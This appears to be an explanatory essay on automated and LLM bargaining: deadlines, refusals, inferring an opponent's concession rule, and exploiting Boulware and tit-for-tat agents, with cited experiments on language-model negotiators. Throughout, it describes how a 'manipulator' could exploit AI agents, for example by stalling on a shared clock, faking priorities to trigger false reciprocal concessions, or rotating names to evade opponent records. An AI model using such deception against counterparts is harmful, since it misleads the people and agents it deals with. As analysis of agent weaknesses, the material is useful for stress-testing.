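Human representatives may be unable to accept an offer worse than one they have already refused, since it is awkward to explain to a client why you accepted 75 after refusing 80. A programmer can impose the same rule on an agent with a single line of code. A manipulator that knows about the rule should save its serious offers until the end.

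The restriction must be strict enough to matter, though. Calabuig and colleagues let the seller go back on a refusal by paying a penalty, provided it doesn't fall too far below the price it refused. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for every 1 that the seller comes down. After refusing 80, which would have gained it 20, the seller could come down to about 66.7, where the penalty would cancel its remaining gain of 6.7. If the rules let the seller fall that far, a buyer with the final offer can push it down to that price, so the earlier refusal gives the seller no protection. The two sides then agree immediately. In general, refusals stop mattering once the seller can give up at least 1/(1 + penalty rate) of the gain it refused.

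Binding refusals help the seller when there is a second buyer who values the item highly enough. Calabuig and colleagues find that the buyers then compete and the seller gets a higher price without delay.

### Do people use the clock strategically?

People often reach agreement just before a deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied laboratory negotiations with a fixed time limit and found "a striking concentration of agreements reached in the very last seconds". This concentration varied much less across set-ups than the agreed terms did. Similarly, in one sample of civil cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself.

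Late deals don't prove that anyone is exploiting the deadline, because people may need the time or be putting off a hard decision. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) separated these explanations by comparing the same game with and without a deadline. Their 96 participants could communicate only through offers and replies, so the experiment is also close to a human test of a structured offer protocol.

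In each game, a proposer and a responder had 25 tokens to divide, worth 5 cents each. The proposer offered the responder a whole number of tokens. If the responder refused, the proposer could raise the offer or end the game with nothing for either side. Each person played 25 games against changing partners, with no deadline, a three-minute deadline or a one-minute deadline.

In theory, the deadline reverses the result. Without one, the proposer always prefers to add one more token than to end up with nothing, so the responder should keep refusing until it gets 24. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer 1. The actual results, counting failed games as zero, were:

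| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accepted offer | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| Proposer's average earnings per game | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average earnings per game | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The deadline moved the division in the predicted direction, but by about 3 tokens instead of 23. Proposers still came out ahead after allowing for the extra failures. With a one-minute deadline, they gained about 1 token per game, while responders lost more than 3, most of which went to neither side.

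The timing suggests that proposers delayed on purpose. With a one-minute limit, 87.5% of agreements came in the last 10 seconds. With a three-minute limit, the final proposal came on average a minute later than with no deadline, so the participants didn't need that long to agree. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final proposal.

Gneezy and colleagues also ran a version in which the proposer could abandon the first responder and turn to a second. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. In the last five games with the deadline, the average fell to 7.07, as players learned to settle later and responders accepted less.

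Late bargaining can waste a lot of value. The AEA RCT Registry entry for a planned study, *Bargaining and Deadlines*, mentions a closely related earlier experiment in which about 25% of negotiations failed even though a profitable deal existed. Stubbornness may also weaken the pressure a manipulator relies on. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that high time pressure makes people concede more and reach agreement more often, but the effects are weaker against an inflexible opponent.

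### Should a target reveal its deadline?

*Using final deadlines strategically in negotiation* points out that many negotiation guides tell people to keep their deadlines secret. *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) found that revealing them helps, although negotiators expect the opposite.

One side's final deadline ends the talks for both. Suppose the seller has to leave after round 5, but the buyer thinks there are ten rounds. In round 5, the seller makes large concessions to save the deal, while the buyer holds firm because it expects plenty more offers. If the buyer knew about the deadline, it would also have to hurry. A running cost, by contrast, can fall on only one side.

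The follow-up experiment in Moore's *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it and how good each side's alternatives were. Negotiators benefited from revealing their deadlines even when their alternatives were poor. *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines* (Gino and Moore, 2008) makes the same case. Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over problems with their data, and Gino's co-authors now keep a public record of where the data in their joint papers came from, including the 2008 paper. Being listed there isn't evidence against it, but Moore's earlier paper is safer to rely on.

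Moore's advice seems to conflict with Sandholm and Vulkan's model, in which any sign of an early deadline invites the other side to wait. But the model's agents can reveal a deadline only by making an offer that concedes something, while people can announce one without conceding. An agent under a structured offer protocol is in the same position as the model's agents, unless the protocol has a field for deadlines.

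### Can language models tell when time is short?

A deadline can be a number of rounds or a time on the clock. An agent can count rounds from the record of offers, but it can't tell the time from that record unless someone adds timestamps. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) shows how much this difference matters.

In each negotiation, two copies of the same model bargained over a job offer with seven terms, including salary, location and holiday. Each turn contained a free-text message and a structured proposal, and either side could accept or take an outside option. The time limit was 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute. All agents learned the limit at the start, and in one of the two conditions they also saw the remaining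 time at every turn.

Sehgal and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time of their tests in November 2025. It reached a deal in 4% of negotiations (12 of 300) when told the time limit once and in 32% (97 of 300) when shown the remaining time. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The model could therefore negotiate under a limit but managed its time badly.

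Other models varied widely:

| Model | Deals when told the limit once | Deals when shown the remaining time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The GPT-5.1-chat-latest pairs spent much of their time talking, writing about 630 words per negotiation, which takes roughly 250 seconds at the simulated speaking rate. But the model still missed deadlines when Sehgal and colleagues stopped counting speaking time and shortened the limits. With 30 seconds, it closed 1% of negotiations when told the limit once and 84% when shown the remaining time. With two minutes or more, it closed all of them in both conditions. An offers-only protocol would save the time spent on messages,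 but this model could still miss a short deadline.

The change in acceptance matters more to a manipulator than the change in deals. In the main experiment, the odds that GPT-5.1-chat-latest would accept an offer of a given value were more than six times as high when it could see the remaining time. Offers were no better overall in that condition. A visible countdown therefore makes this model easier to close a deal with, and perhaps easier to extract concessions from. A model that loses track of time is a poor target for brinkmanship, because it may let the deadline pass without realising that it should give in.

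The model also responded to pressure when it wasn't told how much time was left. A note at every turn to act with urgency produced even more deals than the countdown did. A counterpart that can send messages could try sending such notes itself. If it can only make structured offers, it would have to create the urgency through the timing of those offers.

Sehgal and colleagues tried two other remedies in May 2026. Repeating the original limit at every turn raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%. Telling it to estimate before each move how much time remained raised the rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% with a countdown in the same batch. The same instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did and slightly worsened GPT-5-mini's results.

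Neither agent in these experiments was trying to exploit the other, and both could send messages. The study therefore identifies a weakness that a manipulator might use, but doesn't demonstrate a successful attack. The tests with round limits described earlier don't provide that evidence either. Liang and Xu's numbers-only agents settled after about three rounds out of ten on average, so the deadline probably put little pressure on most of them.

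### Slow replies on a shared clock

When two negotiators share a clock, one can reduce the number of replies the other has time to make by answering slowly. This doesn't work under a limit of ten rounds, because a slow reply uses no extra rounds. Suppose the clock allows 60 seconds and the buyer takes 3 seconds to answer. If the seller answers almost instantly, the buyer has time for about 20 replies. If the seller takes 17 seconds each time, the buyer has time for three. The slower seller removes most of the buyer's chances to test its price while making only valid offers.

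A faster agent can also time its offer to be the last one that can be accepted. If the seller knows that the buyer needs 3 seconds to respond, it can send its final ask with just over 3 seconds left. The buyer can still accept in time, but a counter-offer would arrive too late for the seller to answer. But if the buyer sometimes needs 4 seconds, the seller will lose some sales, much as in Ma and Manove's model.

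The target's own thinking also uses up time, so a manipulator would hardly need to stall against a target that thinks for long enough. In Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, agents plan and bargain under the same deadline, so deciding how long to think is part of deciding how to bargain. Sehgal and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-8B, which generated about 2,500 tokens (chunks of text) of reasoning before each message. The two negotiators exchanged only about two messages before time ran out, compared with about eight when reasoning was switched off. GPT-5 had a similar problem, generating about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and getting through two or three messages per negotiation.

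Delay can affect people even when they have plenty of time. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* describes three studies in which students and more than 400 American adults bargained over products such as mugs and USB drives. Unexpected delays made buyers more likely to complete the purchase, and a 90-second delay sometimes also raised the price. One of the researchers, Desai, suggests that customers who have put in time and effort start to see the deal differently. That explanation may not apply to software, which doesn't give up its own time by waiting.

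A target that notices a slow reply still can't easily tell why it was slow. A seller that takes 17 seconds may be stalling, reasoning at length or waiting for a busy server, and the offer looks the same in each case.

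## How can a manipulator learn the target's strategy by probing?

Stalling until round 10 helps a manipulator only if the target will concede by then, so the manipulator benefits from knowing how the target sets its offers. It can infer this passively, by bargaining normally and studying the offers it receives, or actively, by probing. For example, a seller is probing if it repeats an ask of 122 only to see whether the buyer moves. A seller that asks 122 in the hope of selling at that price isn't probing, though it still learns something from the answer, and the target receives the same valid offer either way.

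### Holding an offer for two rounds

Suppose the buyer has raised its offer from 50 to 68 by round 6, while the seller has also been lowering its ask. The buyer's offers could fit either a time-based rule, which raises the offer as rounds pass, or a tit-for-tat rule, which matches the seller's concessions. The simplest way for the seller to find out is to repeat its last ask in rounds 7 and 8. A time-based buyer will keep raising its offer, but a tit-for-tat buyer will stop because it has no new concession to match.

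| Buyer's rule | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-based, β = 0.5 | 68 | 74.5 | 82 |
| Absolute tit-for-tat | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Three parts time, one part tit-for-tat | 68 | 72.9 | 79.7 |

Holding an offer for one round may not be enough, because some tit-for-tat rules copy a concession that the other side made several steps earlier. If the seller stops conceding in round 7, a buyer with a lag of one round would still raise its offer in that round, in answer to the seller's concession in round 6, and would stop only in round 8. If the buyer's lag were longer, the seller would have to hold its offer for more rounds.

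The seller loses very little by running this test. The protocol has no penalty for delay, and if the buyer is time-based, its offer rises by 14 while the seller concedes nothing. The main risk is that the buyer leaves.

However, holding too early can mislead the seller. A Boulware buyer with β = 0.2 offers 50.02 in round 2 and 50.12 in round 3, so when rounded to whole numbers, its offers look like those of a tit-for-tat buyer that has stopped conceding. The seller can tell the two apart by making a large concession. A tit-for-tat buyer will answer a cut of 10 with a rise of 10, while the Boulware buyer will hardly move. A seller that opened at 180 has room for several such cuts.

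### Reading a limit from three offers

Once the seller knows that the buyer follows the clock, it can estimate the buyer's limit. Suppose the buyer opened at 50 and then offered 52, 58 and 68 when 20%, 40% and 60% of the time had gone. With time measured as a fraction of the deadline, the time-based rule from the first section becomes:

offer = 50 + (limit − 50) × time^(1/β)

The calculation takes three steps:

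1. The buyer had risen by 2 at 20% of the time and by 8 at 40%. Doubling the time multiplied the rise by four, so the exponent 1/β is 2 and β is 0.5.
2. At 20% of the time, the rule has covered 0.2², or 4%, of the distance from the opening to the limit. If 4% of the distance is 2, the whole distance is 50 and the limit is 100.
3. The third offer provides a check. The rule predicts 50 + 50 × 0.36, which is 68, as observed.

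The seller can now predict offers of 82 in round 8, 90.5 in round 9 and 100 in round 10.

Rounding the offers does not necessarily hide the limit. If the buyer rounds to the nearest 10, the seller sees offers of 50, 60 and 70. The first shows no rise, so the seller uses the other two. Between them, the rise doubled from 10 to 20 while the time grew by half, which gives an exponent of about 1.71 and a limit of about 98.

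That estimate is close partly by luck, since buyers with very different limits could have sent the same rounded offers:

| Buyer's limit | β | 20% of time | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.83 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |

The fourth offer separates them, so rounding delays the seller by a round or two. The delay matters only if the seller has to act before then.

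### What the manipulator has to know first

The calculation relies on knowing the deadline. In the running example both sides know it, but suppose the buyer has a private deadline of ten rounds and the seller has to guess. A wrong guess does not affect the estimate of β, which depends only on how the rises compare with each other. It does affect the estimated limit, and the error grows quickly for buyers that concede late:

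| Deadline the seller assumes | Estimated limit, β = 1 | Estimated limit, β = 0.5 | Estimated limit, β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 rounds | 90 | 82 | 66 |
| 9 rounds | 95 | 90.5 | 80 |
| 10 rounds (correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 rounds | 105 | 110.5 | 131 |
| 12 rounds | 110 | 122 | 174 |

If a seller assumes the wrong deadline, its estimate of the distance from opening to limit is off by a factor of (assumed deadline / true deadline)^(1/β). A seller that knows the limit can instead calculate the deadline. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes methods by Sim and colleagues that use this relationship between limit and deadline.

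The seller can predict the buyer's next offer without knowing the deadline. In the example, the offers follow 50 + 0.5 × round², which gives 82 in round 8 whether the buyer plans to stop at round 10 or round 12.

The seller also has to know the general shape of the buyer's rule. Shah and colleagues fitted language models' offers with an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. One such curve gives offers of 49.4, 52, 58 and 68 in rounds 0, 2, 4 and 6, almost the same as those of the buyer above. But it reaches only 78 in round 8 and 84 in round 10, and never goes above 88. A seller that assumed the usual time-based rule would hold out for 100 and get nothing.

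### Estimating with noise and more than one issue

Real offers are less tidy than these. To handle them, a manipulator can use several methods that researchers in automated negotiation developed mostly to help agents reach good deals and avoid exploitation.

Bayesian updating starts with a list of possible opponent types and a probability for each. After every offer, the agent raises the probability of the types that were likely to make that offer and lowers the others. Zeng and Sycara (1998) use this method to estimate a reservation price. Baarslag and colleagues call that version the oldest and most popular approach.

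Suppose the seller thinks that limits of 80, 100 and 120 are equally likely, and the buyer offers 68 in round 6. In the seller's records, 10% of buyers with a limit of 80 offered about that much at that stage, as did 40% of those with a limit of 100 and 20% of those with a limit of 120. The updated probabilities are in the same proportions, at 14%, 57% and 29%, which gives an average limit of about 103. The method handles noise well, but it depends on the records, so the seller will underestimate the limit of a buyer that concedes unusually late.

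Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) extended this approach to offers that cover several issues. Their method keeps one set of hypotheses about what the opponent cares about and another about how fast it concedes. If an offer would be too generous under one hypothesis about the opponent's preferences, that hypothesis loses probability. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of issues, and ten issues can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. A faster version therefore learns the importance of each issue separately, and several competition agents have used it.

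Curve fitting applies the method of the worked example to many offers instead of three. The program guesses the unknown numbers in the rule, measures how far the resulting curve is from the actual offers, adjusts the guess and repeats until the fit stops improving. Hou (2004), in *Predicting agents tactics in automated negotiation*, used this to predict an agent's behaviour from its previous offers alone, and found that it obtained better deals than the standard concession rules. A technical report on the method, *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, adds that an agent can use it to predict its opponent's deadline and limit and to abandon hopeless negotiations early. Hou's method assumes that the other agents use one of a few known families of rules, so the report's claim that it needs no prior knowledge of them is true only of their particular settings.

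A Gaussian process does not require a formula for the opponent's rule. It treats many smooth curves as possible, gives more weight to those that pass close to the offers seen so far, and produces a forecast with a margin of error that widens further into the future. Williams, Robu and colleagues (2011), in *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*, built an agent that uses the forecast as follows:

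1. It finds the time at which the opponent's expected offer will be worth most, after allowing for the cost of delay.
2. It works out which offer of its own would be best at that time.
3. It concedes towards that point, and repeats the calculation as new offers arrive.

In the running example, a seller following this procedure would wait until round 10, because delay doesn't reduce the deal's value and the buyer's offers only go up. If each round destroyed 30% of the deal's value, the seller would do best to wait until round 8.

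The agent beat the leading entrants from the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest between programs that bargain through offers. *IAMhaggler2011*, by Williams, Robu and colleagues, describes an agent of that name that used the same kind of forecast and came third in the 2011 competition.

All these methods improve with more data. Baarslag and colleagues note that people may exchange as few as ten offers in a negotiation, while software agents can exchange thousands in under a minute. They also point out that the opponent may change its behaviour in response to the offers it receives, a problem that more data does not remove. For example, a seller that cuts its price sharply to test for tit-for-tat may teach an adaptive buyer to expect more cuts.

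### Learning across repeated encounters

A manipulator that meets the same target many times can run a different test each time. It can also search directly for the highest price the target will accept.

Suppose a buyer accepts any price up to 100, and the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer per encounter. The seller starts with a range of 60 to 200 and always tries the middle of the remaining range, so it asks 130, 95, 112, 103, 99, 101 and 100. It finds the limit in seven encounters. Four end without a sale, and the other three earn the seller 35, 39 and 40.

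Real targets may accept the same price on some days and refuse it on others. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method by Saha and Sen for this case. The seller first finds prices the buyer always accepts and prices the buyer always refuses. The seller then tests several prices in between, estimates the chance of acceptance at each, and draws a smooth curve through the results.

For *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered a rule-based agent in the GLEE Competition, where people, language-model agents and simpler programs bargain with one another. Some of the games allow free-text messages. In one type of game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pot that loses value with each round. Srivastava and Aqlan modelled each opponent as accepting any share of the pot above a threshold. Of the 19,454 opponents that both refused and accepted offers in the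 same game, 93.1% were consistent with a single threshold.

That figure is weaker evidence that the opponents were predictable than it appears. Srivastava and Aqlan's agent normally raised its offer above any amount the opponent had already refused, so an acceptance would usually fit a single threshold, whatever rule the opponent was using.

In one common set-up, the estimated median threshold was 51% to 52% of the pot for an opponent that lost nothing by waiting, and 28% for one that lost 20% of its value each round. By the model's estimate, half of all thresholds fell within about four to seven percentage points of the median. A manipulator could therefore start with a decent guess about the threshold of a target it had never met.

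The agent also kept a record of individual opponents, which it began to use after 25 games against the same name. A target could keep such a record too and treat known probers with suspicion. But a counterpart that can easily register new names could stay below that threshold by changing its name every 24 games.

A manipulator can change names and still use what it has learned. Srivastava and Aqlan ran four agents under separate names and fitted their model of opponents to all four agents' games. They did this to evaluate their own rules, but a manipulator could use the same arrangement to run unprofitable tests under three names and negotiate for real under the fourth.

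A small sample can still mislead. Srivastava and Aqlan adopted a particular last-minute counter-offer after opponents had accepted it ten times out of ten. A tactic that works only 74% of the time would succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. In this case the tactic was reliable, and opponents accepted it in 670 of 738 attempts.

A manipulator that has the target's code may not need to probe. Srivastava and Aqlan published their agent's code, and when they reran it on their logs, it reproduced 139,071 of 139,072 moves to the cent. This reproducibility makes the agent easy to audit, but it would also let anyone with the code and the same data tables predict its offers. Vente and colleagues discuss this conflict and conclude that an agent should be predictable only to its user.

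### How readable are language models?

A language model may have habits regular enough for a manipulator to exploit, even though it has no written concession rule to discover and its offers can vary from run to run. For example, the sellers in Ríos and colleagues' study often opened at round prices.

The best evidence without free text comes from the house sale run by Shah and colleagues, who fitted a separate curve to the buyer's and the seller's offers in each negotiation. From these curves they calculated a rigidity index. An index of 0 means that the agent conceded steadily throughout, and an index near 1 means that it made its concessions in one short burst. The median results were:

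| Model | Buyer, free text | Buyer, numbers only | Seller, free text | Seller, numbers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The buyers rank in the same order in both versions, and each model's index barely changes. A manipulator that had studied these models in conversation could therefore have roughly predicted how they concede when they can send only numbers. The individual curves are much less reliable than the medians, because each curve has four adjustable parameters and the average negotiation lasted only about five turns.

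Shah and colleagues also report that buyers from all four models anchored at $225,000 in the numbers-only version. They describe this anchor as the opening offer, although in their formula it is the middle of the curve. The seller's limit was also $225,000, but the buyers could not see it. They probably took the number from their own instructions, since the prompts that Shah and colleagues printed for a related set of experiments gave the buyer a target price of $225,000. If the main prompts did the same, opening at that price would be a serious weakness, because the seller could learn from the first offer what the buyer's owner hoped to pay.

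The related experiments varied how much time pressure each side faced and how good its alternatives were. In the numbers-only runs, GPT-4.1-nano's buyers anchored at $231,000 to $234,000, GPT-4o-mini's at about $226,500, and the other two models' at or near $225,000. A seller could often have recognised GPT-4.1-nano from its first offer. But the same model had anchored at $225,000 in the main experiment, so what a manipulator learns about a model under one prompt may not hold under another.

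Newer models also have recognisable styles. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on *TERMS-Bench*, with free-text messages allowed. They sorted the models into five styles, such as opening high and holding firm, opening high and then conceding, and accepting readily. The counterpart program had six personalities, ranging from candid to openly hostile. Behaviour differed much more between models than it did for each model across the personalities, and no model changed style.

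A manipulator that can identify the model behind a target could therefore learn a lot by practising on its own copy. Zhang and colleagues' set-up probably exaggerates how well this would work, because they ran the models at a temperature of zero, which removes almost all randomness, and gave them all the same instructions. A manipulator would not usually know what instructions the target's owner had written. However, when the researchers replaced the artificial prices with ones from Amazon listings, the ranking of 11 models by surplus captured hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90).

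### Can language models do the probing?

A manipulator could use a language model to study its target as well as to bargain with it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a second copy of the model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent so that the first copy can try out its moves. The simulator is instructed to assume the best outcome for the first copy when uncertain. A manipulator should be wary of that instruction, because a simulated buyer that gives way too easily would encourage a seller to hold out too long with the real one.

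The evidence that models learn about an opponent during a negotiation is weak. In *TERMS-Bench*, the average error in each leading model's estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and stance stayed level or grew over the ten rounds.

This result has three limitations. Most of the total error came from misjudging the counterpart's stance, but a manipulator cares more about the counterpart's limit. The easiest negotiations may also have closed early, which would leave harder cases in the later averages. Finally, the models had no instructions to make offers in order to learn from the replies.

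Zhang and colleagues then gave the models better information. In one version, they gave a model the exact probabilities calculated from the offers and messages so far. This closed 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible play, and 18% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. It made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. In another version, they told the model the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the benchmark's approximation of perfect play.

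So Claude Opus 4.7 could make good use of a definite limit but got almost nothing from a list of probabilities. A manipulator could work around this by having an ordinary program run the tests until it had a precise estimate, then pass that estimate to the model.

However, knowing the target's exact limit does not help every model. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for individual users, with a program as the opponent. If the user's agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that and refuses to move. The paper describes this as deliberately harsher than the behavior of current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know, according to work it cites by Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

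Knowing what the other side wants can even coincide with a worse result. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle and free text allowed. In some runs they gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. In the table, a score of 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal:

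| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's score fell, although with 100 negotiations per condition the drop could be due to chance. The models had understood the lists, since in their private reasoning they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But the sellers tended to use the information to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down what it would give and what it wanted back before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the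 failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

These models received the priorities in their prompts, so the experiment does not test whether they could have discovered those priorities by probing. It also concerns trades between several terms. A known limit is much easier to exploit when price is the only term, because the seller only has to ask for slightly less than the limit and wait.

A seller can also profit from differences between buyers without estimating anyone's limit. Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful models in their tournament used a sequence of offers to charge different buyers different prices. If a seller starts high and comes down slowly, the keener buyers tend to accept early and pay more, while the others wait and pay less.

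A manipulator also doesn't need a language model to collect and use statistics. Srivastava and Aqlan's agent chose its moves by fixed rules, usually in less than a millisecond, and played 117,280 games without calling a language model. It based many of its demands on records of how earlier players had fared, but these records helped only a little in the bargaining games. When Srivastava and Aqlan replayed some of those games without the records but kept a few hand-set limits on the agent's demands, its average result fell by only about one percentile point.

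## How are predictable concession rules exploited?

Once a seller knows which rule the buyer follows, it can calculate its best sequence of offers. The seller should wait if the buyer is Boulware, and open very high and then come down if the buyer plays tit-for-tat.

### Waiting out a Boulware buyer

Suppose the buyer follows the time-based rule with β = 0.5. It offers 90.5 when 90% of the time has passed and 100, its limit, at the deadline. The seller can ask 200 in every round and then accept the buyer's last offer, which gives the seller the whole bargaining zone. The seller doesn't need to know the buyer's limit, because waiting is the best reply whatever the limit is.

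A smaller β delays the buyer's concessions without preventing them, since the formula ends at the limit for every β:

| β | Offer at 90% of the time | Offer at 99% | Offer at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 67.4 | 95.2 | 100 |

In the running example, the buyer makes its last offer at the deadline, so the seller gets 100 in every row. If the buyer had to make its last offer in round 9, a small β would help it a lot. A small β would help much less on a fast clock with thousands of offers, because well over 99% of the time would have passed by the last offer before the deadline.

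If the seller makes the final offer instead, the price depends on how the buyer decides what to accept. Under the usual test, the buyer compares the seller's ask with the offer it would make next. Its rule gives 100 for round 10, so it accepts an ask of 100 even though it never offered that much. A buyer that compared the ask with the last offer it sent would refuse anything above 90.5.

The seller also risks missing the deadline. With β = 0.5, waiting from round 9 to round 10 raises its gain from 30.5 to 40, which is worthwhile if the chance of losing the deal is below 24%. With β = 0.2, the gain rises from 19.5 to 40, and the seller can tolerate a risk of up to 51%. So a buyer with a smaller β gives the seller more reason to wait for the last round.

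The same buyer does well against a seller with a matching rule. If the seller's ask falls from 110 to 60 with the same β, the two meet at 80, whatever β is. But if the seller uses a β of 0.2 against the buyer's 0.5, the price is about 87, and with 0.1 it is about 91. Each designer therefore wants a smaller β than the other's. If both use 0.1, the price is 80 again, but they agree after 95% of the available time, instead of 77% when both use 0.5.

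### Opening high against tit-for-tat

Waiting doesn't work against an absolute tit-for-tat buyer, which stays put until the seller moves. But this buyer also matches concessions from prices that it would never have paid. Since both sides move by equal amounts, they meet midway between their opening prices:

price = (buyer's opening + seller's opening) / 2

If the buyer opens at 50, a seller that opens at 110 gets 80 and one that opens at 150 gets 100. This would happen even if the buyer were immune to anchoring.

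The seller doesn't have to guess the right opening price. It can ask 200 in round 1 and 150 in round 2. The buyer matches the cut of 50 by raising its offer from 50 to 100, and the seller accepts in round 3. The seller gets the whole zone, even though both prices it asked were more than the buyer could pay.

Relative tit-for-tat, which matches ratios, raises the buyer's offer from 50 to 62.5 when the seller cuts its ask from 200 to 160. Again, both of the seller's prices are far above the buyer's limit. Under this rule, the ask multiplied by the offer always gives the same number, so the two sides meet at the square root of the product of their openings:

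| Seller opens at | Price against absolute tit-for-tat | Price against relative tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 80 | 74.2 |
| 150 | 100 | 86.6 |
| 180 | 100 | 94.9 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |

The buyer gives away less under the relative rule for the same opening, but a seller that opens at 200 still takes everything. The number of steps makes no difference under either rule, so one cut of 50 raises the buyer's offer as much as ten cuts of 5.

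Combining time and imitation doesn't remove the weakness either. The buyer from the previous section that gives time three times as much weight as the seller's behaviour had offered 79.7 by round 8. If the seller still won't lower its price, this buyer offers 87.8 in round 9 and 97 in round 10.

### Concessions measured in utility

When offers cover several terms, a tit-for-tat buyer needs a way to compare a lower price with an earlier delivery date. It can give each offer a utility, a score for how good the offer is for one side. The agent Nice Tit-for-Tat does this. It learns an estimate of the other side's preferences, uses it to judge what deal would be good for both, and moves towards such a deal when the other side does.

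False priorities could mislead an agent like this. The seller described earlier saves 6 by delivering in March but pretends that March costs it 10 more than June. If it switches its offer from June at 95 to March at 95, a buyer that believes the pretence thinks the seller has given up 10 and raises its own offer by 10 in return. In fact, the new offer is 6 better for the seller than the old one.

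The buyer could avoid estimating the seller's preferences by counting only how much each new offer improves on the last one for the buyer. But March is worth 12 more to the buyer than June, so if the seller offered June first and then switched to March, the buyer would credit it with a concession of 12. The seller could do this without creating any false belief about its costs.

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (Buron, Guessoum and Ductor, 2019) describes the assumptions behind the two main ways of estimating preferences. One method counts how often each value appears in the opponent's offers and assumes that the opponent prefers the values it proposes most often and cares most about the terms it changes least. A seller could exploit this by including June in its first five offers and changing only the price. The seller would risk nothing if those prices were all far above the buyer's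 limit.

The other method is Bayesian, and the version that Buron and colleagues use assumes that the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate. A seller can also satisfy that assumption by planning offers that would concede at a steady rate if it really had the preferences it is faking.

Buron and colleagues built an agent to negotiate the sale of a supplier's unpaid invoices to a funding company, with no fixed deadline for the talks. The agent predicts the opponent's next offers, simulates how the talks might continue after each of its own possible moves, and picks a promising move. Neither an ordinary tit-for-tat agent nor Nice Tit-for-Tat beat it. A manipulator could use the same kind of search to find weaknesses in a target, although not losing to a rule is a weaker result than exploiting it.

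### How much can an opponent gain?

Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent earns against a strategy than it would earn in equilibrium. Write G(s, b) for the seller's expected gain when the seller uses strategy s and the buyer uses strategy b. Then

exploitability of b = (largest G(s, b) over all s) − G(s\*, b\*)

where s\* and b\* are the equilibrium strategies.

In a game such as poker between two players, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, every equilibrium gives the same result and exploitability is never negative. Bargaining is different because both sides lose if they fail to agree, and because the equilibrium depends on the details of the protocol. For the Boulware buyer that ends at 100, the seller's best reply earns 40. Its exploitability depends heavily on what we compare that with:

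| Comparison | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known limits, buyer moves last | 61 | 1 | 39 |
| Equally patient sides, no deadline | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Known limits, seller moves last | 99 | 39 | 1 |

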